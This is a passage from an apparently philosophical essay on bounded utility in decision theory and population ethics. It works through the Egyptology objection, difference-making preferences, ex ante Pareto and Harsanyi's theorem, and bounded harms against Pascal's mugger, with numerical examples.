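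Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to accept. If we could greatly improve the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty, they argue, we couldn't plausibly call that trivial just because many great things happened in remote galaxies long ago. (A bounded function of the total can also favour prospects that are better for no one and worse for some, as Kosonen shows.)

The complaint resembles an older one called the Egyptology objection. Jefferson McMahan raised it in 1981, though people often credit Derek Parfit. It originally applied to the view that a world is better when the average life in it is better. On that view, having a child improves the world only if the child raises the average over everyone who ever lives. To know whether their child would do that, a couple would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems irrelevant.

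*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) uses the objection against bounded utility. Wilkinson defends a principle called Background Independence, which says that adding the same amount to every possible outcome of two prospects never changes their ranking. The running function violates it. Suppose an agent with k at ten billion can either create ten billion good lives for certain or flip a coin to create 40 billion or none. If nobody else ever lives, the sure option adds 0.5 to expected utility and the flip adds 0.4. If 100 billion other people have good lives in any case, the sure option adds 0.0076 and the flip adds 0.0121. The ranking switches at ten billion other lives, so the agent can't choose until it knows whether history contains more than that. Wilkinson also raises the practical worry that we know too little about the remote past for a theory that depends on it to give us much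 guidance.

The past matters much less when the stakes are ordinary. Suppose the sure option creates 100,000 lives. The ranking then switches at the same ten billion only if the flip offers 200,001 lives, which makes its average better by only half a life. With k this large, a known background can decide an ordinary choice only when the options are almost tied.

### When the background cancels

Defenders of bounded utility can explain why the past rarely matters. As with any secure amount, a known background of b lives multiplies the utility of every further gain by the same factor, k/(b + k), and raises the scale constant to k + b. The common factor can't affect the ranking of options, and gains much smaller than k + b have utilities almost proportional to their size. So saving 200 people counts about twice as much as saving 100, whether the world contains ten billion other lives or 10¹⁴.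 The ratio of 25 million compares the same act in two different worlds, which nobody has to choose between.

The common factor cancels only approximately when the stakes are comparable to k + b, which is why 100 billion other lives could reverse the choice about the coin flip. The exponential is the only function that always rises, has an upper limit and satisfies Background Independence exactly. Even with the exponential, the common factor doesn't cancel if the agent is giving up something it values separately, such as its own comfort.

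Beckstead and Thomas mention a proposal to avoid this problem by counting only value in the agent's causal future, roughly the events that it could still influence in principle. Ancient Egypt then no longer affects the choice, but the proposal can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose that 100 billion people will have good lives over the next few thousand years whatever anyone does, and that the choice between ten billion sure lives and the coin flip comes after that. The agent plans today to take the flip, because those people are in the future and count. When the time comes, they are in the past and no longer count, so it takes the sure option.

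### When the background is uncertain

The common factor k/(b + k) is larger when b is smaller. An agent that doesn't know b therefore gives extra weight to the possibility that the world contains few good lives. Suppose that in the coin-flip choice, b is equally likely to be zero or 100 billion. The agent takes the sure option, because the difference in utility if b is zero is about 22 times the difference if b is 100 billion.

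This weighting causes more trouble when an option's success depends on the background too. Suppose another galaxy, which we can't influence, will contain 10²² good lives with a probability of one half and none otherwise. We can create nobody (A) or choose one of two ways to create lives in our own galaxy (B and C). The table gives the total number of lives in both galaxies:

| Prospect | Probability 1/2 | Probability 5 × 10⁻¹³ | Otherwise |
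|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²² | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10²² | 10²² | 0 |
| C | 10²² + 10³⁴ | 0 | 0 |

C creates a trillion times as many lives as B, with a trillion times the probability. But C creates them only if the other galaxy is already full, when utility is within about 10⁻¹² of its limit. Compared with creating nobody, both options add almost exactly 5 × 10⁻¹³ to expected utility, but C always adds slightly less than B, however many lives it creates. An agent with k set to ten billion therefore prefers B. If the other galaxy were certain to be empty, C would be about a trillion times as good as B.

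Beckstead and Thomas, who devised this kind of case, show that every timid theory ranks B at least as high as C for some such numbers. They say that modest dependence on unaffected lives might be acceptable, but find dependence this strong deeply troubling.

However, the example requires an almost perfect correlation between our success and the other galaxy's population. Some correlation would be natural, since both might depend on how easily life survives. But if there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance that C succeeds while the other galaxy is empty, C is better again. So the example shows that unaffected lives can matter a lot, but not that they often would in practice.

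Beckstead and Thomas give another example, which doesn't need such vast numbers. Everyone in Utopia lives extremely well, and its historians have good evidence that people in the past did too. But the historians can't rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a terrible past. The Utopians can either give everyone alive a modest benefit, which works only if the official history is true, or give a few people a similar benefit, which works only if the conspiracy theory is true.

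To put numbers on this, suppose there is a 0.999 chance that 10¹⁴ good lives already exist and a 0.001 chance that only ten billion do. One policy adds a million good lives in the first case and nothing in the second. The other adds 100 in the second case and nothing in the first. With k at ten billion, the expected gains are:

- A million lives if the official history is true: 0.999 × 10⁶ × 10⁻¹⁸ = 1.0 × 10⁻¹².
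- A hundred lives if the conspiracy theory is true: 0.001 × 100 × 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ = 2.5 × 10⁻¹².

The agent chooses the second policy, although a linear agent would regard the first as about ten million times as good. The bounded agent would make the same choice whenever the probability of the conspiracy theory was above about 1 in 2,500. An improbable story therefore controls its choice, which is what it adopted the bound to prevent.

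This happens only if the effects of the two policies depend on which history is true. If the first policy helped the million people either way, the agent would choose it, because it would do better even if the conspiracy theory were true. Most real policies help the same people whatever happened in the distant past.

The exponential does far worse here than the running function, even though it handles a known background perfectly. With k at ten billion, it gives one life in the smaller world as much weight as about 10⁴³⁴² lives in the larger one. An agent with this function would help the hundred even if the probability of the conspiracy theory were 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰.

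Pascal's mugger can use the same kind of doubt. Suppose an agent with k at 100 years remembers 100 million happy years. If it is certain of those memories, it won't give up one further year for any promise with a probability below about one in 100 million. The mugger says that the memories are false, that the agent has lived for only 30 years, and that he will extend its life enormously in exchange for one year. If he is telling the truth, accepting the offer adds almost 0.77 to utility. If he is lying, losing the year lowers utility by only 10⁻¹⁴. The agent therefore accepts if it gives his story a probability above about one in 77 trillion. The bound still protects the agent from most muggers, but the probability required for this story is only about a millionth of that required for the usual promise.

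### Why Background Independence isn't enough

Wilkinson argues that theories which satisfy Background Independence also face a version of the Egyptology objection, unless they accept fanaticism. Suppose someone prefers saving 1,000 people for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, whatever the known value of past events. Now let that value be uncertain, with a probability curve that has a very wide peak and very long tails. If the peak is wide enough, saving the 1,000 people hardly changes the chance that the total value exceeds any given level. The long shot, if its prize is large enough, raises that chance by more at every level. It therefore stochastically dominates the sure option, so the person has to prefer it.

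For Cauchy distributions, one common family of such curves, the required width is the sure payoff divided by the long shot's probability. Here that is a billion lives. The tails must also extend without limit in both directions, so the past could have been arbitrarily bad. Dominance can't arise in this way when the background is a number of good lives, which can't fall below zero. The sure option then guarantees a total at least 1,000 above the lowest possible background, which the long shot doesn't.

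Wilkinson thinks the person's position is worse still if research could settle the uncertainty. In his example, the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, and he calls this the Indology objection. The person must prefer the long shot until the research is complete, even though they know they will then prefer the sure 1,000 lives, whatever historians discover. It seems irrational to wait years for research before making a judgment that every possible result would support.

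An agent with the running function avoids this second objection. When it is uncertain about the past, an option's expected utility is an average of its expected utilities under each possible history, so if the agent would prefer the sure option whatever it discovered, it already prefers that option. But the agent violates Background Independence, so the original objection still applies in full, and a discovery about the past can change what it should do. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2023) calls an argument of this kind perhaps the most immediately compelling one for fanaticism, and defends its premises against objections from Russell and Goodsell.

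### Counting the difference the agent makes

An agent could avoid all this by leaving out the lives that would exist anyway. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) define the difference an agent makes as how much better the outcome is than if the agent had done nothing. They distinguish this from what the agent causes directly. If Jacinta jumps into a pond to save a child whom Abdullah was about to rescue more efficiently, she causes the rescue but makes things worse by getting in his way.

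The agent must subtract the lives that would exist anyway before it applies the running function. If it applied the function to the total and then subtracted the utility of doing nothing, every option's utility would fall by the same amount, and the agent would make the same choices as if it had subtracted nothing.

With k at ten billion, this approach deals with both cases from Beckstead and Thomas. In the two galaxies case, C now has an expected utility of almost 0.5 and B has 5 × 10⁻¹³. In Utopia, helping the million is again about ten million times as good as helping the hundred. The approach also removes the fear of ruin that made an agent let someone die to eliminate a 10⁻²⁰ risk to a very large future. Eliminating that risk now has an expected utility of at most 10⁻²⁰, while saving one person has a utility of 10⁻¹⁰.

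Many people seem to think about charity in this way. Greaves and colleagues describe a donor called Evie, who can spend $1,000 on global health or on reducing the risk of human extinction. Her money has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction. Donors in her position often choose global health and say they are averse to risk. But this explains the choice only if they mind the risk that their own donation will achieve nothing. Aversion to risk about how the whole world turns out may well favour trying to prevent extinction.

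Greaves and colleagues argue that preferences about the difference one makes can't express pure benevolence, a concern that the world should go better. In one of their cases, Jon joins a rescue after a landslide. If the landslide was severe, he will save six people and 14 others will die. If it was mild, he will save two and one will die. If Jon wants to make a bigger difference, he should hope the landslide was severe, even though more people die in that case. Greaves and colleagues concede that this hope may be harmless, since he should join the rescue either way. If he could control how severe the landslide was, the extra deaths would count against the difference he made.

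Another of their cases affects what the agent does. Here it is with their numbers multiplied by 100, so that the outcomes are lives saved, and with the extra benefit on tails set at a billion:

| Option | Total on heads | Total on tails | Difference on heads | Difference on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,000,002,000 | 0 | 1,000,002,000 |

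Both options are certain to leave at least 1,000 people safe and have an even chance of leaving at least 2,000 safe. Only B has an even chance of leaving a billion safe, so B stochastically dominates A. But suppose the agent applies the running function to the difference it makes, with k at 1,000. A then has an expected utility of 0.5. B has only an even chance of a utility below 1, so its expected utility is below 0.5 however many people it saves on tails, and the agent chooses A.

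This is a serious failure, because the function was attractive for making an agent always prefer more. The function is still strictly increasing in the difference made, so the agent still accepts a change that adds lives in some state and loses none in any other. But the agent rejects some improvements in the odds that it would accept if it applied the same function to the total.

The failure gets worse when several people reason this way. Greaves and colleagues describe Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. With their numbers multiplied by 1,000, each safe project saves 2,000 people but also does harm that we can set at the equivalent of 1,000 lives. Each risky project saves either 4,000 people or nobody, and exactly one of the two will succeed if both go ahead. With k at 1,000, the safe project has a utility of 0.5 and the risky one 0.4, so both choose the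 safe one. Together they achieve the equivalent of 2,000 lives saved, whereas the two risky projects together would certainly have saved 4,000. Both men agreed about which outcome was better, but each cared about how reliably he himself made a difference.

Greaves and colleagues don't claim that such preferences are always wrong, and they consider whether wanting a meaningful life could make sense of them. They also point out that maximising the expected difference, with no curve applied to it, avoids both failures. But that is the linear theory, so it isn't available to a bounded function, which needs a curve.

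There is also a difficulty about what "doing nothing" means. A doctor who walks away from a patient in the middle of an operation is hardly doing nothing, yet it isn't obvious which alternative to use as the baseline. One could drop the baseline and compare each pair of options directly, but Greaves and colleagues note that risk-averse agents who do this have cyclical preferences. For example, suppose three states are equally likely and three plans save these numbers of people:

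| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| E | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| F | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

E saves 1,000 more people than D in two states and 2,000 fewer in the other. With k at 1,000, a difference of 1,000 counts as 0.5 and a difference of 2,000 counts as 0.67. If a shortfall counts against a plan as much as an equal surplus counts for it, E beats D by 1.0 to 0.67. By the same calculation, F beats E and D beats F. Whichever plan the agent picks, it prefers another, though all three offer the same chances of saving each number of people.

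### Counting the share of what was possible

The remaining approach is to ask how much of the achievable good an option achieves. Usually this is an extra term in a bounded function of the number of lives. Take the function 1 − 1/n², which favours ten sure lives over a 90% chance of 3↑↑↑3. Let N be the most lives that anyone could bring about, and let w be a weight between 0 and 1. The new function is

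(1 − w) × (1 − 1/n²) + w × n/N.

If N is 3↑↑↑3, ten lives are a negligible share of it, so they score 0.99 × (1 − w). The 90% chance of all N lives scores 0.9 whatever w is. The agent takes the gamble if w is above 1/11 (about 0.091), so even a small weight on the share reverses its choice. In general, the agent will give up any guaranteed number of lives that is a negligible share of N for a chance above 1 − w of getting all N.

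A share term can also motivate an agent whose other utility is close to the limit. An agent that had already secured a billion lives would no longer give up even 10⁻⁶ of utility to save anyone else. Suppose N is now the number of people it could save today, which is ten, and w is 0.1. Each rescue then adds at least 0.01 of utility, 10,000 times what the agent gives up, however many people it has saved before.

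The drawback is that a larger number of good lives can score lower than a smaller number. With w at 0.1, 11 lives out of a possible 1,000 score 0.894, while 10 out of a possible 100 score 0.901. The same reversal occurs for any w above about 0.019. If N is known and the same for every option, the reversal doesn't affect choices, because both terms rise with n and the agent accepts every free improvement.

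If N is uncertain, the reversal can affect choices. Suppose a coin decides whether N, the number of people who can be saved, is 100 (heads) or 1,000 (tails). One plan saves 90 people on heads and ten on tails. The other saves ten on heads and 95 on tails. The second plan stochastically dominates the first, because both have an even chance of saving ten people, and otherwise the second saves 95 and the first saves 90. But with w at 0.1, the first plan scores 0.941 and the second scores 0.905. The agent prefers to save people when there are few to save, much as the agent that counts its own difference prefers to act where it can be sure of having an effect.

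Using a share also requires defining what was possible, and one obvious definition fails badly. Suppose N is the largest amount currently on offer, and the devil offers his trades to an agent whose score is 0.9 times the running function plus 0.1 times the share. Once the agent's current ticket promises many times k years, it scores about 0.91 times the probability that it works. The next ticket promises ten times as many years, which is all of the new N, so it scores about 0.999 times that probability. The agent accepts every trade, including the early ones, and after 50,000 trades it almost certainly dies that night. Yet if k is 100 years and the devil offered the first and last tickets side by side, the agent would keep the first, which scores 0.0089, while the last scores about 10⁻²². Its preferences are cyclic because N changes with each offer.

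Fixing N in advance prevents this, since the score then depends only on n. *No Easy Eutopia*, Forethought's essay on how likely humanity is to reach a very good future, defines a "best feasible future" as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least half of that value. Forethought uses these shares to describe futures, but N could be the number of lives in the best feasible one. A mugger whose promise has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ could then hardly change N.

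But some possible futures are better than the 99.99th percentile, so their share is above 1. If the share can rise without limit, the whole function is unbounded and the agent gives in to the mugger again. The share term therefore needs its own limit. A hard cap at N would work, because the other term keeps rising, so the agent still accepts free improvements.

It may be better to leave out what was possible altogether and use a second bounded term that flattens much later. For example, an agent could use

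0.8 × n/(n + 1,000) + 0.2 × n/(n + 10²⁰).

This is a fixed function of the number of lives, so more is always better. If n is the total number of lives, the function also always favours a stochastically dominating prospect. It improves on a function with a single scale. The agent won't give up ten sure lives for any chance below 0.79%, but it will give up any number below 10²⁰ for a 90% chance of a large enough prize. With only the first scale, it would accept that 90% chance only when giving up fewer than 9,000 lives.

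The curve is almost flat between the two scales, at about 0.8. An agent that has secured a million lives therefore refuses to trade them for a 79% chance of any number, however large, while an agent with only the larger scale would accept if the number were large enough. Adding terms with scales in between would make the agent less cautious there, but those weights and scales would also need justifying. The function's input is again every life there ever is, so the Egyptology objection still applies.

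## Checking the choices against each person's prospects

An agent that applies the running function to the total good in each state ignores what a prospect offers each person, so it can reject a prospect that is better for everybody.

Suppose 1,000 people can each have 10 units of well-being for certain. Alternatively, a single coin flip can give all of them 22 units on heads and nothing on tails. The flip raises everyone's expected well-being from 10 to 11. With k at 1,000 units, the agent compares these figures:

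- Sure option: 10,000/11,000 = 0.909.
- Coin flip: 1/2 × 22,000/23,000 = 0.478.

The agent refuses the flip. It would still refuse if heads gave everyone a trillion units, because an even chance of any total has an expected utility below 0.5.

This choice violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. "Ex ante" means before the uncertainty is resolved (Mongin and Pivato 2018).

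The example concerns people for whom the coin flip is better than the sure outcome. It may look harmless if we imagine the units as years of life, since many people would rather have ten sure years than flip a coin between 22 years and death. But the flip isn't better for those people, so the principle doesn't apply to them.

How far the agent departs from their interests depends on how many of them there are. If a higher expectation of well-being is always better for a person, the flip is better for each of them whenever heads pays more than 20 units. With n people, the agent accepts only if heads pays each of them more than 20k/(k − 10n) units. With k at 1,000:

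| People who share the flip | Units that heads must pay each of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 22.2 |
| 50 | 40 |
| 90 | 200 |
| 99 | 2,000 |
| 100 or more | no finite number |

In every row, each person faces the same kind of choice, and only the number of people changes. With a larger k, it takes more people to produce the same disagreement. When k is ten million, the agent refuses on behalf of 1,000 people only if the prize is between 20 and 20.02 units, but it refuses every prize once the flip applies to a million people.

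### Why no bounded function of the total avoids this

Kosonen proves that the conflict affects every view that combines totalism with a bounded, strictly increasing function of total well-being. She calls such a view "bounded expected totalism" and calls the function the "social transformation function". The function in the running example is one such function.

The function can't be a straight line if there might be any number of people, because the total would then have no limit. Limiting the number of people would help only if the limit were low, since a very high limit doesn't stop an agent from paying the mugger.

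Whether a gamble is better for a person depends on how their good under risk relates to their well-being. On one view, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, one prospect is at least as good for someone as another exactly when it gives them at least as high an expectation of well-being. Under this hypothesis, the agent's preferences can conflict with what is better for a person even when only one person exists. A bounded function has to flatten somewhere, and there a loss removes more utility than a slightly larger gain adds. Let Alice be the only person, with k at 1,000. She can have 1,000 units for certain or an even chance of 1,600 or 500. The gamble has the higher expectation, 1,050 units, but the agent prefers the sure option because its utility is 0.5 and the gamble's expected utility is 0.474.

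One could reply that Alice should be cautious about her own well-being too. Suppose her good is measured by the same running function that the agent would apply if she were alone. The agent's choices then match what is better for her in every case that involves only her. For example, an even chance of 22 units or nothing is better for her than a sure 10, with an expected value of 0.0108 against 0.0099, and the agent would take it.

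Kosonen answers by adding other people whom the choice doesn't affect. Let there be 20,000 of them. On heads, each has a good life worth 10 units. On tails, each has a neutral life, which adds nothing to the total. If Alice gambles, the effects on utility in the two states are:

- On tails, the total falls from 10 to 0, which costs 0.0099.
- On heads, the total rises from 200,010 to 200,022, which adds 0.0000003.

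The states are equally likely, so the agent refuses the gamble. It would refuse however large the prize, because its utility on heads is already within 0.005 of the limit. Yet the gamble is better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else. The agent gives more weight to states that contain little other good, as it did with the Utopians' conspiracy theory. Using the exponential for both Alice and the agent wouldn't help, because the others' well-being depends on the coin.

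If the function has a lower limit as well as an upper one, Kosonen's general proof shows that no other account of Alice's good would match the agent's choices. We can compare leaving Alice as she is with a gamble that gives her a fixed amount d on heads and takes d away on tails.

1. Suppose the agent finds the gamble at least as good as no gamble, whatever the total. Then each step of size d up the scale must add at least as much utility as the step before. After n steps, utility has risen by at least n times the first step, so it has no upper limit.
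2. Suppose instead that the agent finds no gamble at least as good as the gamble, whatever the total. Then each step down must remove at least as much utility as the step before, so utility has no lower limit.
3. If utility has both limits, there is therefore some total at which the agent strictly prefers no gamble and another at which it strictly prefers the gamble.
4. How good the gamble is for Alice depends on her own level of well-being and not on the total. We can hold her level fixed and vary how well off other people are until the agent disagrees with her interests.

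The proof assumes that the gamble and the sure option are comparable for Alice. If they are equally good for her, the agent violates a slightly different Pareto principle, under which a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall.

For example, suppose Alice's own curve also flattens at both ends. If she is very unhappy in a happy world, the gamble can be better for her, because a further loss now matters less than an equal gain, but the agent refuses it because the total is large. If she is very happy in an unhappy world, the gamble is worse for her, but the agent accepts it.

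An upper limit on utility is enough by itself to make the function reject a gamble that is better for Alice and no worse for anyone else, if other people's lives can depend on the same coin. Take any gamble on a fair coin that is better for Alice overall but leaves her worse off on tails. Suppose that, whether or not she gambles, other people live so well on heads that utility is already close to its limit. Her gain on heads then adds almost nothing, while her loss on tails still counts in full, so the function ranks the gamble as worse.

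### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved a related result in 1955. As Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) summarise it, if individual preferences and social evaluation both take the form of expected utility, and social evaluation satisfies a version of the Pareto principle, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

One lottery gives 10 units to one person chosen at random from 1,000. A second has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving 10 units to all 1,000 people, and otherwise gives nothing to anyone. Each person has the same one-in-1,000 chance of 10 units in both lotteries. If lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, then a total of 10,000 must have exactly 1,000 times the utility of a total of 10. The same reasoning applies to any number of people, so utility must rise in proportion to the total, and the function must be a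 straight line. The running function instead gives the first lottery an expected utility of 0.0099 and the second 0.0009.

A bounded totalist accepts expected utility for individuals and for society but rejects the straight line, and so must reject ex ante Pareto, as Kosonen points out. Some writers instead drop expected utility for society so that it can take account of fair chances, a proposal that Fleurbaey and Zuber mention and that goes back to Peter Diamond in 1967. But someone who accepts a bound because the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require one can hardly reject those axioms for society.

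The theorem also holds without several of its assumptions. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) derives expected total utility for finite populations without assuming continuity or completeness. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming expected utility for anyone, and allows the number of people to vary.

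A bounded totalist also cannot keep all the violations small if the function bends sharply. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that a social utility function that nearly satisfies the Pareto conditions lies close to a weighted sum of individual utilities. The gap is at most half the violation that the weakened conditions allow. The running function is nearly straight when k is far larger than any total at stake, which is why a k of ten million almost removed the conflict for 1,000 people. But such a function gives almost no protection against long shots with prizes of that size.

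### Rejecting the principle when people share a risk

The 1,000 people all depend on one coin. If each of them had a separate coin, about 500 would win, and the total would almost certainly be close to 11,000. The expected utility would be 0.917, above the sure option's 0.909, so the agent would accept. A defender of the running function could therefore say that losses that hit everyone at once are worse than the same number of scattered losses, and that ex ante Pareto is mistaken because it doesn't account for this.

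The usual good reasons for limiting the principle don't apply here. Mongin (2017) objects to it in cases of "spurious unanimity", where people share a preference for different reasons, perhaps because they disagree about the probabilities. The 1,000 people all agree about the coin and what follows from each result. Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, restricts the principle to people who share the same evidence, know what is good for them and have rational preferences. He finds the principle very hard to resist in that form, and the example can meet all three conditions.

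*The ex ante pareto principle* (Mahtani 2017) raises another difficulty, which is that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to them. "Alice" might have an even chance of winning a prize while "the winner" is certain to get it, even if Alice turns out to be the winner. This doesn't affect the shared coin, because everyone gets the same amount in each state, however we refer to them.

Concern about inequality is a further reason to depart from people's own prospects, and it favours the shared flip over the separate flips. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) defends a family of criteria that take account of how well-being is distributed but match ex ante criteria when a risk creates no inequality. The shared flip creates none, because everyone gets 22 units or everyone gets nothing, while the separate flips leave about half the people with 22 units and half with nothing.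 Yet the running function overrides people's interests in the shared flip and follows them in the separate flips.

Anyone who limits the principle to independent risks must also accept the verdict on Alice and the 20,000 others. Only Alice gambles in that case, and her choice can't hurt the others, but the agent refuses the gamble because their luck matches hers. Some conflicts remain even with this limit. If others have 9,990 units for certain and k is 1,000, the agent won't exchange Alice's sure 10 units for a 50% chance of 20.01, though this conflict is slight.

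### Adding up bounded individual utilities

Another reply is to apply a bounded function to each person's well-being and then add the results. Harsanyi's theorem requires this form for a fixed population. If each person's utility correctly represents how good a prospect is for them, the sum satisfies ex ante Pareto. The sum is also bounded, since 1,000 people with utilities below 1 can't have a total above 1,000.

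But the limit on total utility rises with the number of people. Suppose each person's utility is x/(x + 10), so that 10 units of well-being have a utility of 0.5. A mugger offers a 10⁻¹⁶ probability of giving 10 units each to 10²⁰ orphans. The offer has an expected utility of 5,000, ten times that of giving 10 units each to 1,000 people for certain. If there is no limit to how many people there might be, total utility has no upper limit and the agent is fanatical again.

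The sum may also rank sure outcomes differently from totalism. With the same function, two people with 9 units each have a combined utility of 0.95, while one person with 20 units and another with none have 0.67, so the agent prefers the outcome with the smaller total. It can avoid this by treating the bounded utilities as the measure of well-being, but then it must accept that no life can contain more than a certain amount of well-being.

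If Bernoulli's hypothesis is true and well-being is measured on the original scale, adding up curved utilities violates ex ante Pareto. The resulting view is ex-post prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off in the final outcome. Gustafsson notes that it can favour a prospect that gives everyone lower expected well-being.

### Giving up totalism

An agent could instead rank outcomes by average well-being. If no person's utility can exceed a limit, the average can't exceed it either, so the agent doesn't need another function to bound it. Kosonen says that average utilitarianism therefore doesn't violate ex ante Pareto.

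This is true if the same number of people exist in every state, but not otherwise. Suppose Alice will be alone on heads and one of 1,000 people on tails. A gamble would lower her utility from 10 to 9 on heads and raise it from 10 to 20 on tails. Her expected utility rises, and nobody else gains or loses. But the gamble lowers the average by 1 on heads and raises it by only 0.01 on tails, so an agent that cares about the average rejects it.

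Averaging has other problems. Kosonen cites what Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. If 1,000 people have 10 units each, adding one person at −10 lowers the average to 9.98, while adding 1,000 people at 5 lowers it to 7.5. The Egyptology objection, which was first raised against averaging, also applies.

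### The principle and the rival theories

For a fixed, finite population, a theory that is linear in total well-being satisfies ex ante Pareto if Bernoulli's hypothesis is true and all expectations are finite, but it is fanatical. If people's own utility functions are curved, the linear theory can violate the principle too. For example, it ranks an even gamble equally with leaving the very unhappy Alice as she is, although the gamble is better for her. Infinite expectations cause trouble even for related principles such as Anteriority, which says that two prospects are equally good overall if they are identical from the perspective of every possible person's welfare, and which made the two lotteries for 1,000 people equally good. *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell 2020) uses an analogue of the St. Petersburg game to show that Anteriority is inconsistent with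 other central principles about the value of outcomes.

Kosonen also points out that ignoring small probabilities, the main alternative way to avoid fanaticism, violates ex ante Pareto. In her example, someone fires a gun into the air at a celebration. Suppose the falling bullet has a 90% chance of hitting one of 900,000 people, all equally likely to be hit, so each has a one-in-a-million chance of injury. If they ignore chances that small, the shot is better for each of them, because they enjoy a few seconds of excitement. But the chance that somebody is hit is far too large to ignore, so the shot is worse overall. She concludes that ex ante Pareto gives no reason to prefer ignoring small probabilities to a bounded function of total well-being.

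## Deciding whether harms are bounded too

An upper limit on utility keeps huge promises from dominating an agent's choices. But the mugger in Yudkowsky's version of the story threatened to kill people, and an agent's response to that threat depends on the utility it assigns to outcomes worse than the baseline.

Write harms as negative amounts, so that five deaths are −5. The formula x/(x + k) can't handle them. With k at 1,000 lives, it gives −1 for 500 deaths and −999 for 999 deaths. It has no value for 1,000 deaths, and for 2,000 it gives +2, as if killing 2,000 people were better than saving any number. The agent therefore needs a separate formula for harms, and the simplest is a straight line:

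U(−x) = −x/k.

This line has the same slope at zero as the running function, so the first death subtracts about as much utility as the first life saved adds.

### Threats against an agent with only an upper limit

Suppose a mugger threatens to cause 10³⁰ deaths unless the agent complies, and the agent gives the threat a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The expected number of deaths is ten billion. With k at 1,000, the threat lowers expected utility by ten million, while all the good that could exist would raise it by less than 1. The agent would let almost ten billion people die to satisfy the mugger, just as an agent whose utility has no bounds would.

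The upper limit does help when an agent is offered a chance of great good in exchange for harm. Kosonen imagines Satan offering Pascal a minute chance of a vast number of happy planets in return for fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. Pascal's utility is unbounded, so he accepts. An agent with only an upper limit would refuse, because a minute chance of even the best outcome would add very little expected utility. But if Satan threatened to create a vast number of miserable planets, the same agent would accept the fifty years of agony to prevent it.

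Accepting a sure loss to avoid a small chance of a larger one is often sensible. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes Kayla, who has a cough that is probably an allergy. She misses her mother's birthday party because of the small chance of giving her grandfather COVID-19. Negative fanaticism extends this caution to every probability above zero. For any finite loss x and any such probability p, there is some finite loss y such that losing x for certain is better than losing y with probability p. If losses count linearly, any y greater than x/p is large enough.

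Making each further harm count for less isn't enough to avoid this. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* responds to a threat to simulate suffering humans by saying that its author's utility seems to be sublinear in the number of humans. But the square root is sublinear too, and it fails against large enough threats just as it failed against large enough promises. Only a lower limit on utility stops every threat of this kind.

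### Adding a lower limit

The mirror image of the running function has such a limit:

U(−x) = −x/(x + k).

Utility now lies between −1 and 1. Starting from the baseline, the mugger's threat lowers expected utility by

10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰/(10³⁰ + 1,000),

which is just below 10⁻²⁰. With k at 1,000, the agent will give up at most 10⁻¹⁷ of a life to prevent it, or about 25 nanoseconds of an 80-year life. Threatening more people makes almost no difference. The proof that the agent isn't fanatical about gains works for losses too, with the signs reversed.

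The protection is weaker if the agent already has a lot to lose, which is another effect of the fear of ruin. Suppose a trillion people are safe, and the function applies to the total. The threat could now take utility from almost 1 to almost −1, an expected loss of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Losing one of the trillion lowers utility by only 10⁻²¹. The agent would therefore let about 20 people die to prevent the threat, although it wouldn't give up more than 10⁻⁸ of a life for any promise with the same probability.

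### Gambling with large harms

A curve that flattens as gains increase makes an agent cautious. A curve that flattens as losses increase makes it gamble, because once many people are certain to die, additional deaths subtract little utility. With k at 1,000, compare a million certain deaths with a coin flip that kills 2.2 million people or nobody:

- One million deaths for certain: −1,000,000/1,001,000 = −0.9990.
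- An even chance of 2.2 million deaths: 1/2 × (−2,200,000/2,201,000) = −0.4998.

The agent chooses the coin flip, although the flip kills 1.1 million people on average. It would make the same choice if the flip could kill 10³⁰ people, because a 50% chance of any number of deaths lowers expected utility by less than 0.5.

The agent will also take much worse odds. Faced with a million certain deaths, it prefers any plan with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of saving everyone, however many people die if the plan fails. The lower bound makes the agent stake everything on a long shot, which is what a bound is supposed to prevent.

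This is an example of negative timidity. Beckstead and Thomas informally describe a negatively timid person as one who turns down a deal that would bring much less suffering with a slightly higher probability. The agent above prefers a 99.9% chance of 10³⁰ deaths to a million certain deaths. Unless one gives up transitivity, rejecting negative timidity leads to negative fanaticism through the same kind of chain that the devil used for gains.

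Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments count especially heavily against negative timidity, because it leads to extreme risk-seeking and because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. For good years, one can at least appeal to Williams's argument that a very long life would become tedious, but tedium would only make a miserable life worse.

One could reply that a lower limit on utility doesn't limit how bad things can be. Each further death may be as bad as the first, even though the agent's attitude to risk gives it less weight. Beckstead and Thomas agree that this attitude is coherent and call it pure risk-seeking. But it is difficult to defend, because risking 10³⁰ deaths for a small chance of avoiding a million is reckless, whereas someone who refuses to risk a trillion lives for the sake of more is only being too careful with something valuable.

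As with good lives, the weight the agent gives to another wretched life depends on how many such lives exist elsewhere. The agent gives it much less weight if distant galaxies are already full of suffering.

### Unhappy lives and lollipops

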